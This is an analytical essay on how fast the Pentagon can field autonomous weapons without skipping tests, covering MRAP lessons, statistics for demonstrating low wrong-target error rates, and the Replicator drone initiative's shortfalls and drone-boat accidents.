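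Timing probably matters more than any of these objections. Casualties had peaked and were falling before many MRAPs arrived. The average medium vehicle was in a unit that had casualties on about 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 for the average heavy vehicle, so the heavy vehicles had fewer deaths to prevent. When Rohlfs and Sullivan adjusted roughly for this, they estimated that heavy vehicles cost $1.4 million to $4.1 million per life saved in infantry units, which is well worth the price. They call this evidence only "very suggestive", but their study is better evidence that MRAPs came late than that they didn't work. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, made both complaints when he called the MRAP "the wrong vehicle, too late" (quoted in Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009).

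Blast tests at Aberdeen could show whether a crew would survive a particular bomb, but not how many deaths a unit would suffer in total, because that depends on what insurgents and drivers do once the vehicle arrives. Testers of an autonomous weapon would face the same limit if the enemy responded by, say, moving its supplies in civilian trucks.

### What the 21-month delay cost

Senators Joe Biden and Kit Bond told Gates in 2007 that delays since February 2005 had caused 621 to 742 deaths. Multiplying about 927 deaths by 67 percent and by 80 percent gives those two numbers. Commanders were forecasting that MRAPs would reduce bomb casualties by those percentages, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2007). If the senators used this calculation, they assumed that an MRAP would have been available in every case. Factories needed about 13 months to go from the first 10 vehicles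 to almost 7,000, so the real number was probably lower.

The figure could be much lower and still be a strong argument for speed. Gates thought the stakes were just as high in 2007. The U.S. Army's *Gates Urges Faster Production of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* reports his warning that each further month of delay would kill scores of young Americans. The economists' adjustment for timing also suggests that the vehicles would have done more good earlier in the war, when the fighting was bloodier.

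But officials spent those 21 months deciding whether they wanted the vehicle at all, and testers caused none of the delay. Gansler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reluctance, including a belief that the war would end soon, a preference for lighter forces and a fear that MRAPs would take money from other programs. The US military bought similar trucks for the Iraqi army more quickly. It signed a contract in May 2006, and the first trucks arrived 90 days later, partly because the order was small and the production line was already running.

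Testing and building at the same time also saved months. If the Navy had waited until the last operational test in June 2008 to approve production, approval would have come 16 months later. The next section sets out how to calculate whether a saving like that is worth the faults testers miss. The 21 months before the first contract are evidence for deciding faster, but they don't justify skipping a test.

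### GAO's conditions and autonomous weapons

GAO's Michael Sullivan told Congress that the MRAP program succeeded partly because it had top priority and nearly unlimited money, which few other programs can have. He also listed four decisions that others could copy: use only proven technology, keep requirements to a minimum, make manufacturers compete, and have the government do the final integration. These lessons come from trucks, and some apply to autonomous weapons better than others.

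Sullivan thought the biggest difference between this program and ordinary ones was that existing technology could meet the requirements. South Africa had used such vehicles since the 1970s, and American bomb-disposal teams had a few in Iraq from 2003. The airframe and warhead of an autonomous drone may be just as proven. A steel hull deflects a blast in much the same way in Afghanistan as in Maryland, but testers have to check target-selecting software again in each new setting.

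Even trucks were proven only against the bombs in use at the time. Insurgents also used explosively formed penetrators, which drive a slug of metal through armor. These made up 5 to 10 percent of attacks and caused about 40 percent of casualties.

The MRAP program's use of competition transfers well to autonomous weapons. Testers can fly rival drones over the same targets and drop the ones that fail, and because the drones are cheap, they can buy more than four of each. Buying from several companies also gives some protection against a recognition fault shared by every copy of one company's software. The program's quick feedback to manufacturers needs more care. Strengthening a hull until it survives the test blast produces a stronger hull, but a developer can tune software to pass a test without making it work better elsewhere, so testers keep some of their data secret.

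A Navy center in Charleston, South Carolina, installed the MRAPs' radios, jammers and other electronics, in 27 major configurations, and checked that they did not interfere with one another. GAO found that the first ten vehicles took two weeks each on average. By March 2008 the installation itself took less than two days. The government could do the same job for drones if its contracts gave it enough access to the manufacturers' software, but it would have to change the order of the work. MRAP testers could replace a missing radio with dead weight because a radio affected the hull and axles mostly through its weight. Drone testers have no similar substitute for a missing camera, because the software's decisions depend on the camera's images. If the government fits a different camera after the recognition tests, testers need to run them again.

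Minimal requirements are the hardest of the four to copy. They worked for the MRAP because the vehicle's main job, protecting its crew from bombs, was also the most urgent safety concern, so one set of blast tests covered both. An autonomous weapon's job and its danger are different, so it needs at least two requirements, one for hitting the right targets and one for not hitting anything else.

Early testing should focus on whether the drone attacks the wrong targets, for the same reason that the MRAP program tested hulls before gearboxes. Troops will notice when a drone crashes, but they may never learn that one has hit a bus. A first phase modeled on the MRAP's would use most of its trials to test the drone against friendly vehicles, civilian traffic and empty roads, with only enough trials against enemy tanks to show that the drone is worth having. The MRAP's rollovers suggest that this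 phase would also need to cover dangers other than recognition errors, since a drone that identifies every vehicle correctly can still lose power and fall, armed, on a village.

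## Working out how much testing is enough

Once testers have decided to check a drone first for wrong-target attacks, they have to decide how many trials to run. In its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense asks the services to reduce the probability of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". So somebody has to choose an error rate the military can tolerate. Testers can then use statistics to calculate the smallest number of trials that would support a claim that the drone meets that rate.

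### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose each trial ends in success or failure, the chance of success is the same every time, and no result affects another. If the weapon's chance of success in each trial (its reliability) is R, its chance of succeeding in all n trials is Rⁿ. A drone that is 90 percent reliable will succeed in all ten of ten trials about 35 percent of the time, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that a drone is more than 90 percent reliable.

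Testers want to run enough trials that a weapon no better than R would probably fail at least one. For a confidence of C, the chance that such a weapon passes them all must be at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, testers divide ln(0.1), which is −2.303, by ln(0.99), which is −0.01005. The answer is 229.1, so they need 230 trials.

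| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Average failures in 2,000 attacks at exactly that reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 200 |
| 99% | 90% | 230 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 2 |

The documentation for reliability, a software library for engineers, gives the same answer of 2,995 for the last case.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence means a system worse than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

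Suppose a drone gets through 230 trials without attacking a wrong target, and a fleet of these drones then makes 2,000 attacks. The trials support a claim, with 90 percent confidence, that the error rate is no more than 1 percent, which still allows an average of up to 20 attacks on wrong targets. A drone with an error rate of 0.3 percent would pass the same test about half the time, and a fleet of them would average about six such attacks. To show with the same confidence that the fleet would average no more than one, testers would need about 4,600 trials without an error, more than twice the number of attacks the fleet makes.

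For very rare failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers a RAND estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show that self-driving cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. It finds the required mileage prohibitively high under every statistical method it compares.

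The formula also applies only if every trial succeeds. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, warns against lowering the confidence level in response to a failure. Testers can plan in advance to allow one failure, but the test gets longer. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence then takes 388 trials. With software, testers will usually want to fix the fault instead, but the repaired program is a new version, so they have to start the count again.

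### Why autonomous weapons need more evidence

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble combat. Suppose a drone never attacks the wrong target in clear air but does so in 5 percent of attacks through smoke. If a fifth of its attacks in combat are through smoke, its overall error rate will be 1 percent, or about 20 wrong targets in 2,000 attacks. Testers who fly all 230 trials in clear air will see no errors. Another thousand trials in clear air would raise the confidence they calculate but provide no evidence about how the drone performs in smoke.

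Independent trials are harder to achieve with software than with artillery shells. Manufacturing faults vary from shell to shell, so testers learn something each time they fire another. Every copy of a drone's software has the same faults, so flying 230 drones past the same parked bus is closer to one trial of the software than to 230. Testers should count the different situations they test, though even these may not be fully independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls independence an approximation "at best" for successive decisions by a self-driving car's software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and uses a separate probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

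Software updates cause a more basic problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) says that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. If a team can run five live trials a day and developers release a new version every two weeks, each version gets only 70 trials before the next release. Completing 230 would take 46 days. If all 70 trials are clean, solving the formula for reliability, R = (1 − C)^(1/n), supports a claim of only 96.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. That allows about 65 wrong-target attacks in 2,000. The team could report 700 clean trials across ten versions, but no single version would have passed more than 70.

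Testers also need to record what kind of failure they saw. Ten failures in 1,000 trials give the same reliability figure whether the drone crashed ten times or attacked ten buses. Salako and Muhammad find that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about self-driving cars, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that when a car's safety monitor brakes, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The same difficulty would affect any weapons trial in which a person can call off an attack. Testers who count every attack that an operator stops as a success are partly measuring the operator's performance, not just the weapon's.

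### Getting more from a small test budget

Testers can run more trials in simulation. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends running large batches of simulated cases to find the conditions in which the software always succeeds or always fails. Testers then run their live trials in the conditions in between, where they learn the most. If the live results disagree with the simulated ones, testers correct the simulator and run the batch again.

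Testers can also use live trials to measure how wrong the simulator is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method called SureSim, in which they simulate many scenes, pick some at random and repeat those with the real robot. In simplified form:

estimated error rate = error rate in all simulated scenes + (live error rate − simulated error rate, both in the repeated scenes)

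Suppose a drone's software chooses the wrong target in 3 percent of 10,000 simulated scenes. Testers then repeat 200 of those scenes live. The software got 4 of the 200 wrong in simulation and gets 7 wrong live, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Adding that difference to the original 3 percent gives a corrected estimate of 4.5 percent. The estimate's margin of error is narrower when the simulator better predicts which scenes the software will get wrong live.

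SureSim needs a random selection of live trials, while under the guidebook's approach, testers would pick the most informative ones. A team using both approaches with 200 live trials would have to split the trials or adjust the statistics for how it chose them. Neither approach helps much with very rare errors. If the software makes an error in one of every thousand live scenes, there is an 82 percent chance that 200 live trials will include no errors, in which case testers can't tell whether the simulator reproduces such errors accurately.

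Testers can learn more from each live trial by using designed experiments, which change several conditions at once. With ten weather factors at ten settings each, they can cover every pair of settings, such as low sun with heavy dust, in about 120 well-chosen trials. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems includes this kind of method, called combinatorial testing. It works well if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. Testers could miss a fault that occurs only when low sun, dust and snow combine, and covering every combination of three settings would take at least 1,000 trials. They could also miss a fault that appears only some of the time if they try each pair only once.

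Testers also can't schedule conditions such as fog, and they can vary only the conditions they have thought of. A designed set of tests includes rare conditions about as often as common ones, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in combat unless testers weight the results by how often each condition occurs there.

After an update, testers can run regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that the new version still handles them. The manual also mentions differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs. A team could run the old and new versions on 50,000 recorded images and have people check only the images on which the two disagree. This would save a lot of work, but it would miss any error the two versions share. Testing on recorded images also leaves out the flight, the radio link and the operator. The recognition results may also change if developers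 compress the model to fit a drone's computer, which the manual tells testers to consider.

The guidebook also suggests code isolation as a way to reduce testing. If developers keep safety-critical code separate from the rest, testers can retest lightly after a change to other code, such as a map display. This helps less with an autonomous weapon's target recognition, since developers may have to update it often and a light retest would be hard to justify.

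Old trials still provide some evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much they provide for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor starts out 80 percent confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Under the least favorable assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer. If the assessor already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 from winter raises confidence that the car meets the summer target from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving adds less and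 less.

The earlier testing counts for little in the new conditions, even though the change is fairly mild. The method also depends on believing that the new conditions are probably no worse, but in a war the enemy is trying to make them worse. The example also keeps the software fixed. Zhao and colleagues extend this reasoning to new versions, but the assessor still has to justify a belief about how the versions compare. Such a belief may be reasonable for a patch that repairs one known fault, but it's much harder to justify after developers have retrained the whole model.

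Evidence from laboratory tests or from similar systems can also reduce the number of live trials. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for using it cautiously. With no failures, it becomes:

confidence = a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here a is the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g, and b is the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If a is 80 percent, g is 0.1 percent and b is 1 percent, 90 clean trials are enough for 90 percent confidence, compared with 230 under the simple formula. The two kinds of confidence differ, and the one used here is the probability that the weapon meets the limit. If a is only 50 percent, the number of trials rises to 243. Whether the assessor can justify skipping the extra 153 trials depends entirely on how good the earlier evidence was, and people running a rushed program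 have a strong incentive to be optimistic about it.

Finally, testers can track how reliability changes from version to version. If the rate of wrong-target errors falls from 8 percent to 4 and then to 2, they can fit a curve and estimate when it will reach 1 percent. The guidebook suggests doing this for measures such as major failures and incorrect decisions, but warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. Zhao and colleagues consider the forecasts useful for planning but unsuitable for safety decisions. A new version may not be more reliable than the last, so Bloomfield and colleagues want some road testing of each one. Testers also need separate curves for mission failures and wrong-target attacks, because a version that crashes much less often could score better overall even if it attacks more buses.

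### Weighing delay against faults

All of these methods take time, and troops may die while they wait for the weapon. A simple rule can help officials compare the risks. Let:

- L be the cost of each week without the weapon
- p be the probability that it has a serious fault that testers have not yet found
- H be the harm that the fault would do each week in the field
- d be the number of weeks the remaining tests will take
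- F be the extra cost of retrofitting weapons that troops already have

Waiting costs Ld. If troops get the weapon now, the expected cost is p(Hd + F), assuming that testers find the fault when the tests end and engineers fix it straight away. Fielding while testing continues is better when Ld is larger than p(Hd + F), or:

(L − pH)d > pF

In an invented example, each week without a drone costs the equivalent of $10 million, mostly in casualties. There is a 20 percent chance that the drone has a serious fault, which would do $15 million of harm a week. The tests would take eight weeks, and a retrofit would cost $60 million. Waiting for the tests would cost 8 × 10 = $80 million, while fielding the drone now would cost an expected 0.2 × (8 × 15 + 60) = $36 million, so it is better to field it now. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a fault exceeded 44 percent.

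Other changes to the numbers can reverse the answer. If the fault would do $60 million of harm a week, then pH is $12 million, which is more than L. Each week in the field then does more harm than good on average, so waiting is better however long the tests take. With the original numbers, waiting is also better if the tests take less than about 12 days, so spending money on faster tests can remove the reason for fielding early. In the MRAP program, waiting was very harmful and a retrofit could fix the most serious fault. In a near-war period, L has to be multiplied by the chance that fighting starts before the tests finish, which strengthens the case for completing them.

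The team can also choose to run just some of the remaining tests before fielding, and even a few trials can be worth a lot. Suppose the 20 percent chance is of a fault that makes the drone attack a wrong target one time in ten. After 22 clean trials, the probability of the fault falls to 2.4 percent, and the expected cost of fielding falls from $36 million to about $4 million. At five a day, the trials take less than a week. If the fault appears only one time in a hundred, the same 22 trials lower its probability from 20 percent to about 17. So it makes sense to look for common faults before fielding and keep looking for rare ones afterward.

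Officials can also field fewer drones at first, which reduces H and F but also gives up some of the benefit. Salako and Muhammad describe research on staged deployment of self-driving cars, in which developers limit the risk early on and expand deployment as evidence of safe operation builds up. Combat use can supply some of that evidence for drones if someone records what the drones hit.

The rule doesn't work when a single error could do irreversible harm, because it treats harm as a weekly amount that stops once engineers fix the fault. A retrofit may stop drones from attacking buses, but it can't help the passengers on a bus they have already hit. Some errors could also have consequences that continue long after the repair, for example if drones attack a neutral country's ship and that country enters the war.

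Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fault in the first example also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of such an attack. If officials value the harm at $10 billion, this adds $10 million a week to H, and the rule still favors fielding now. If they value it at $100 billion, it adds $100 million a week, and the rule favors waiting. The decision now depends on a dollar value that nobody can measure and a probability that testers would need thousands of trials to establish.

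Deaths caused by waiting are also irreversible, so the risk of irreversible harm does not automatically justify delay. But commanders can see the losses from waiting build up and can stop waiting at any time, whereas a fault shared by a whole fleet can do most of its damage in a morning, before anyone notices it. Adding all harms and benefits into one total also lets a benefit to soldiers cancel out harm to civilians.

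The rule is therefore a reasonable guide for mission failures, such as drones that crash or miss. For wrong-target attacks, officials would do better to set a maximum error rate first and apply the rule only to weapons that stay within it. If they can't run enough trials to show that a drone stays within that rate, they can still restrict where it flies and what it may attack, so that it has fewer chances to attack the wrong target.

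## Buying autonomous weapons to a deadline in the Replicator initiative

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, promising that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon had to weigh the risk of delay against that of fielding systems with faults that testing might have caught. American troops had been dying while they waited for MRAPs, whereas Replicator was meant to prepare for a possible war with China over Taiwan, which officials feared could start as early as 2027. Replicator is therefore a useful case for studying how such a deadline affects testing, although the Pentagon has kept most of the details secret.

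### The promise and its cost

Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of "all-domain, attritable autonomous" systems within 18 to 24 months, which set the deadline at August 2025. All-domain meant they could work in the air, on land, at sea or in space. Officials had sensors and supply vehicles in mind as well as weapons. The attack drones the Pentagon has named include the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, both semi-autonomous in the versions described publicly.

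The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a request to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal 2023, $200 million that Congress provided for 2024 and a $500 million request for 2025. Congress never passed a regular defense budget for 2025. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insider history published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman think that a $500 million item in a July 2025 law provided the money instead. If they are right, about half the planned money arrived a month before the deadline.

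### How officials chose the systems

Hicks announced the number before anyone had chosen the systems. Her team had checked only whether the Pentagon's existing and proposed budgets contained enough systems that were ready, or "ready-enough", to make the goal realistic.

Military commands then described what they needed, and the armed services nominated systems to meet those needs. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work. Its staff and others looked at how many units each factory could make, what the units would cost and which existing contracts the Pentagon could use. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. According to Hicks and Sherman, these steps normally take one to two years. The first deliveries followed in May 2024.

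She approved a second group in the summer of 2024. It included software to let different kinds of drones communicate and work together. The Pentagon announced those choices that November, nine months before the deadline. For most other systems in this group, whoever nominated a system had to fund it, which gave the services a reason to nominate only what they really wanted.

Some candidates had already been through field trials. Hicks said Replicator drew partly on an experimentation program called RDER, in which the Pentagon had field-tested an initial 23 projects and judged only nine mature enough to hand to the services. But Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in a footnote that some systems nominated for Replicator still needed hardware or software development.

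### Parallel approvals and concurrency

In an August 2024 speech, Hicks said officials had moved quickly by confirming the need together on a secure call, instead of sending a memo from a combatant command to the Joint Staff and then to a service, and waiting weeks for each. She told the audience not to mistake this for concurrency, adding that "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done."

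Reviewing a request in parallel is different from concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system while its tests are still running. If three offices each need three weeks to review the same request, working at the same time instead of one after another cuts the total from nine weeks to three, and they see the same evidence either way. With concurrency, officials commit the money before they have all the test results. If a factory builds 40 boats a month and testers find a steering fault after six months, the military has 240 boats to repair.

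Parallel approvals carry some risk when one office needs another's answer. A command might approve a drone for a mission assuming it can fly 100 kilometers, while testers are finding that it can fly only 60. Hicks and Sherman list the testing community among the groups that affected whether programs moved forward, and complain that many officials could stop a program but none could ensure its success. Their remedy was to bring people together so that everyone got what they needed to say yes. For a tester, that could mean getting a test range and six boats sooner, or being pressured to sign off. The public account doesn't show which happened more often.

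Hicks's description fits how the Pentagon approved the systems better than how it built them. BlackSea Technologies makes the GARC, a 16-foot drone boat that both Replicator and the Navy bought. By August 2025 the company had delivered more than 100 and was building dozens a month, while trials were still exposing faults in their control software. This overlap of production and testing is concurrency, though mistakes cost much less with a small boat than with a fighter jet.

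But concurrency wasn't necessarily a mistake. Hicks and Sherman themselves quote GAO's praise for the MRAP program, which included its "concurrent approach to producing, testing, and fielding the vehicles". They also note that the MRAP was a ready-made vehicle that did not depend on emerging technology. Replicator copied the MRAP's schedule, but its products were not always as mature. Building early makes sense if engineers can fix most faults with a software update, though the update then needs testing too. It makes less sense if the hull is faulty or the boat is wrong for the job.

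### Hundreds delivered by the deadline

The Pentagon seems to have delivered hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator at DIU, said at a Brookings Institution event that August that his team had supplied hundreds of drones. He added that there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

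Allen's count is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. He had left in June, so it may omit up to two months of deliveries. The figure in the Congressional Research Service's paper also comes from a single former official. The exact number is classified, and some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they never learned the target. Still, the Pentagon has not announced that it met the goal, though it has had good reason to.

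People involved disagree about the cause. The Washington Times's sources blamed slow contracting, new companies whose products were still prototypes, wildfires in California and a new administration that gave the initiative low priority. One former official said that the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy some itself. Late funding was probably a cause too. None of these explanations involves testers holding up the drones, and the MRAP's 21 lost months were similar in that respect.

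The Pentagon then moved Replicator from DIU to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command. It confirmed this to The Washington Times in November 2025. Some insiders saw the move as a natural next step because DIU had always meant to hand the work over, while others feared that the rest of the military would lose access to it. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) attributed the new group's far larger budget to Replicator's failures.

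Hicks and Sherman reply that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They write that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met its goal that August and, if it did not, "cannot say why." They add that it may have met the goal since, and that it was also meant to change how the Pentagon buys things. They point to support from Hicks's successors, including Pete Hegseth, who told Congress in 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides". They estimate that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator bought.

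This is a reasonable defense of the initiative's influence, but it provides little evidence of reliability, because Congress can spend billions on a type of weapon before anyone knows how well the first ones work. Outsiders also can't check the claim that Replicator was on track in January, since the delivery schedule is secret. The claim could well be true, but faulty software or a lack of money could still have put the program behind over the next seven months.

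### What the Wall Street Journal found

On September 26, 2025 (DroneXL, 2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was moving Replicator partly because it was not progressing fast enough. The newspaper's mostly anonymous sources said that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. Three of about a dozen systems were incomplete or only concepts when officials selected them. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft treats this as a lack of upfront vetting.

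Officials had committed to three unfinished systems out of twelve, and testers could not yet have tried those three in full. An MRAP manufacturer, by comparison, had to supply trucks for the Aberdeen testers to blow up. An unfinished system isn't always a bad choice, because a two-year program leaves some time for development.

With the Switchblade 600, meeting the deadline conflicted with reliability. The drone had struggled in Ukraine, and an Army intelligence center suggested that it would be vulnerable to communications jamming. AeroVironment, the manufacturer, said it had since made extensive improvements. According to the Journal's sources, the Army declined to buy the newer version for Replicator because switching would have caused delays.

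Whether the Army was right depends on how likely a war was during the wait. In an invented example, the newer drone arrives six months later than the old one, and the chance of war is 2 percent in those months and 20 percent over the following four years. If the Army buys the old drone, it has something to use in either period, a total chance of 22 percent. If it waits, it has a better drone for the later period but nothing for the first six months. Waiting is then the better choice if the new version is more than 10 percent more useful than the old one, and resistance to jamming could easily make that much difference. The Army could also buy a few old drones for training and wait for the rest. A fixed August deadline discourages both options, because drones that arrive later don't count toward the goal.

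This calculation leaves out any value the drones have in deterring China before a war starts. Hicks and Sherman put considerable weight on deterrence, which is the best argument for having some drones in place by the deadline. But the drones are a weaker deterrent if Chinese commanders expect to be able to jam them.

#### Software for several makers' drones

The Pentagon also struggled to find software that would let large numbers of drones from different companies locate and perhaps attack a target together. Hicks's plan depended on such software because a few operators cannot steer thousands of drones one by one, and drones that cannot share information may all go after the same ship.

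During a 2024 exercise in the Pacific called Project Kahuna, software from Anduril connected drones from several manufacturers. People familiar with the exercise told the Journal that the drones sometimes struggled to coordinate and to perform tasks when they were out of the operator's sight. This is a serious weakness because operators depend on the software most when they can't see the drone.

Testing each drone separately would not have shown how reliably they worked together. Suppose a mission needs a scout drone, a boat, an attack drone and the software that connects them, and each works 90 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all four work together only about 66 percent of the time. That figure is optimistic because it leaves out faults that appear only when the parts are connected, such as two programs using different formats for a position.

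Shared software reduces the number of connections to build. A dozen systems make 66 possible pairs, but each system needs only one connection to a common program. Every drone then shares that program's faults, so the program needs more testing than any single drone. Replicator selected much of this software in its second group, after it had started delivering drones. The Journal also reported that the military repeatedly changed the software on the GARC, adding costs and setbacks. Each change would have made earlier trials less useful as evidence.

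Similar problems appeared in August 2025 at an event in California meant to show off technology Replicator had acquired. A BlackSea boat's rudder failed and the boat drifted away. A possible problem with the launch tubes delayed an Anduril drone. The software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them.

The problems with the rudder and the launch tubes were mission failures. The misidentified objects are more worrying, because the same error on an armed boat could lead to an attack on the wrong target. The published accounts leave out what the boats misidentified and how often, so nobody outside the program can calculate an error rate. Some participants called the event a success and said that mishaps were part of taking risks. That's fair for an experiment, but Replicator was meant to deliver systems that troops could use, and the event took place in the month of the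 deadline.

### The drone boat accidents

Two accidents earlier that summer involved boats in Navy tests. On June 23, 2025, a drone boat being towed in a California harbor suddenly started its engine, then overtook and capsized the support boat. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. The participants stopped work for a safety review and began adding procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

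In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the stalled boat appeared to be a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other appeared to be a GARC.

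A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Products from different companies had to work together, as in Project Kahuna. After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

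The Navy ran its own program for small drone boats, so the drone boat accidents of that year were not necessarily all Replicator failures. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) presents the GARC as part of the Navy program. The two efforts overlapped, because DIU had acquired technology for the Navy's tests and the Journal's sources said Replicator bought hundreds of GARCs. Nana Bianca's *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarizes a separate Journal investigation, which found that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in a Navy exercise that May and that sailors had warned of possible deaths.

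| Date | What happened | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Different makers' drones struggled to coordinate in Project Kahuna | Replicator, according to the Journal's account |
| May 2025 | More than a dozen drone boats failed off California | Navy exercise, with no clear public link to Replicator |
| June 2025 | A towed drone boat capsized a support boat | Navy test, using a make of boat that Replicator also bought |
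| July 2025 | A GARC hit a stalled Corsair | Navy test, using technology that DIU had acquired |
| August 2025 | A rudder failed, a launch was delayed and software misidentified objects | Event to show Replicator's systems |

Only the first and last rows are clear evidence against Replicator. The June and July accidents are still relevant, because a fault in a GARC or its control software could affect the boats that either program bought.

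### Whether officials skipped required tests

No public source appears to show an official waiving a required test for a Replicator system. Several of the known faults appeared in tests and exercises, where a military should want to find them. The Navy's safety review and the pause in the L3Harris contract suggest that people acted on at least some of what they found.

This is limited reassurance because Replicator is secret enough that outsiders might never hear of a waiver, including a waiver of the senior review for autonomous weapons. More importantly, the services decide much of the testing themselves, so a program on one of the faster routes can test too little without needing a waiver.

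The most direct evidence of weak testing comes from anonymous sources who told the Journal that DIU did not rigorously test platforms and software before buying them. Other sources blamed the services for pushing systems that weren't ready. Both complaints could be true, since the services nominated the systems and DIU helped match them to commanders' needs. The complaints suggest that testers often started work after officials had chosen the systems, when a bad result could lead to a repair or a paused contract but could no longer easily change what the Pentagon bought. Neither complaint amounts to an accusation that someone broke a testing rule.

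The inspector general's work doesn't settle the question either. In July 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024) announced a review of how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems for the needs of Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead a war with China. A system could pass every test and still be a poor choice for those needs. For example, the Journal's sources said that BlackSea had not designed the GARC for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific, and more reliability testing would not change that.

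The office finished its report on September 2, 2025. The public page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that the report is classified and that no redacted version exists. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says only that the evaluators made one recommendation, which could be anything from a minor change to paperwork to a major change in how the Pentagon picks weapons. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the investigation as ongoing, so even people advising Congress may not have known it was over.

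NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a later report, from October, in which GAO found that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. This gives some reason for concern about the Pentagon in general, but the finding is not specific to Replicator, and a project can depart from a guideline without skipping a required test.

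The available evidence suggests that the deadline affected what officials bought and when they tested it more than whether they followed the formal rules. The Switchblade decision is the best-documented example, because the Army reportedly knew about the weakness and that a newer version existed.

### LUCAS, an attack drone based on an existing design

A later program got an attack drone into combat faster by starting with a design that already worked. The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported that SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed it by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed-136. DefenseScoop gives a price of $10,000 to $55,000, compared with roughly $100,000 for a Switchblade 600. The Pentagon has not publicly named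 LUCAS as part of Replicator.

The official timeline is impressively short. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to speed up its purchases of cheap drones. By December, US Central Command had a LUCAS squadron in the Middle East under Task Force Scorpion Strike. On December 16 the USS Santa Barbara launched a LUCAS drone in the Arabian Gulf. The Navy described this in Naval Aviation News (2026) as the first successful launch of LUCAS from a ship. According to the article *LUCAS*, the drones were in combat by February 28, 2026, during the US attacks on Iran. That is less than eight months after Hegseth's order.

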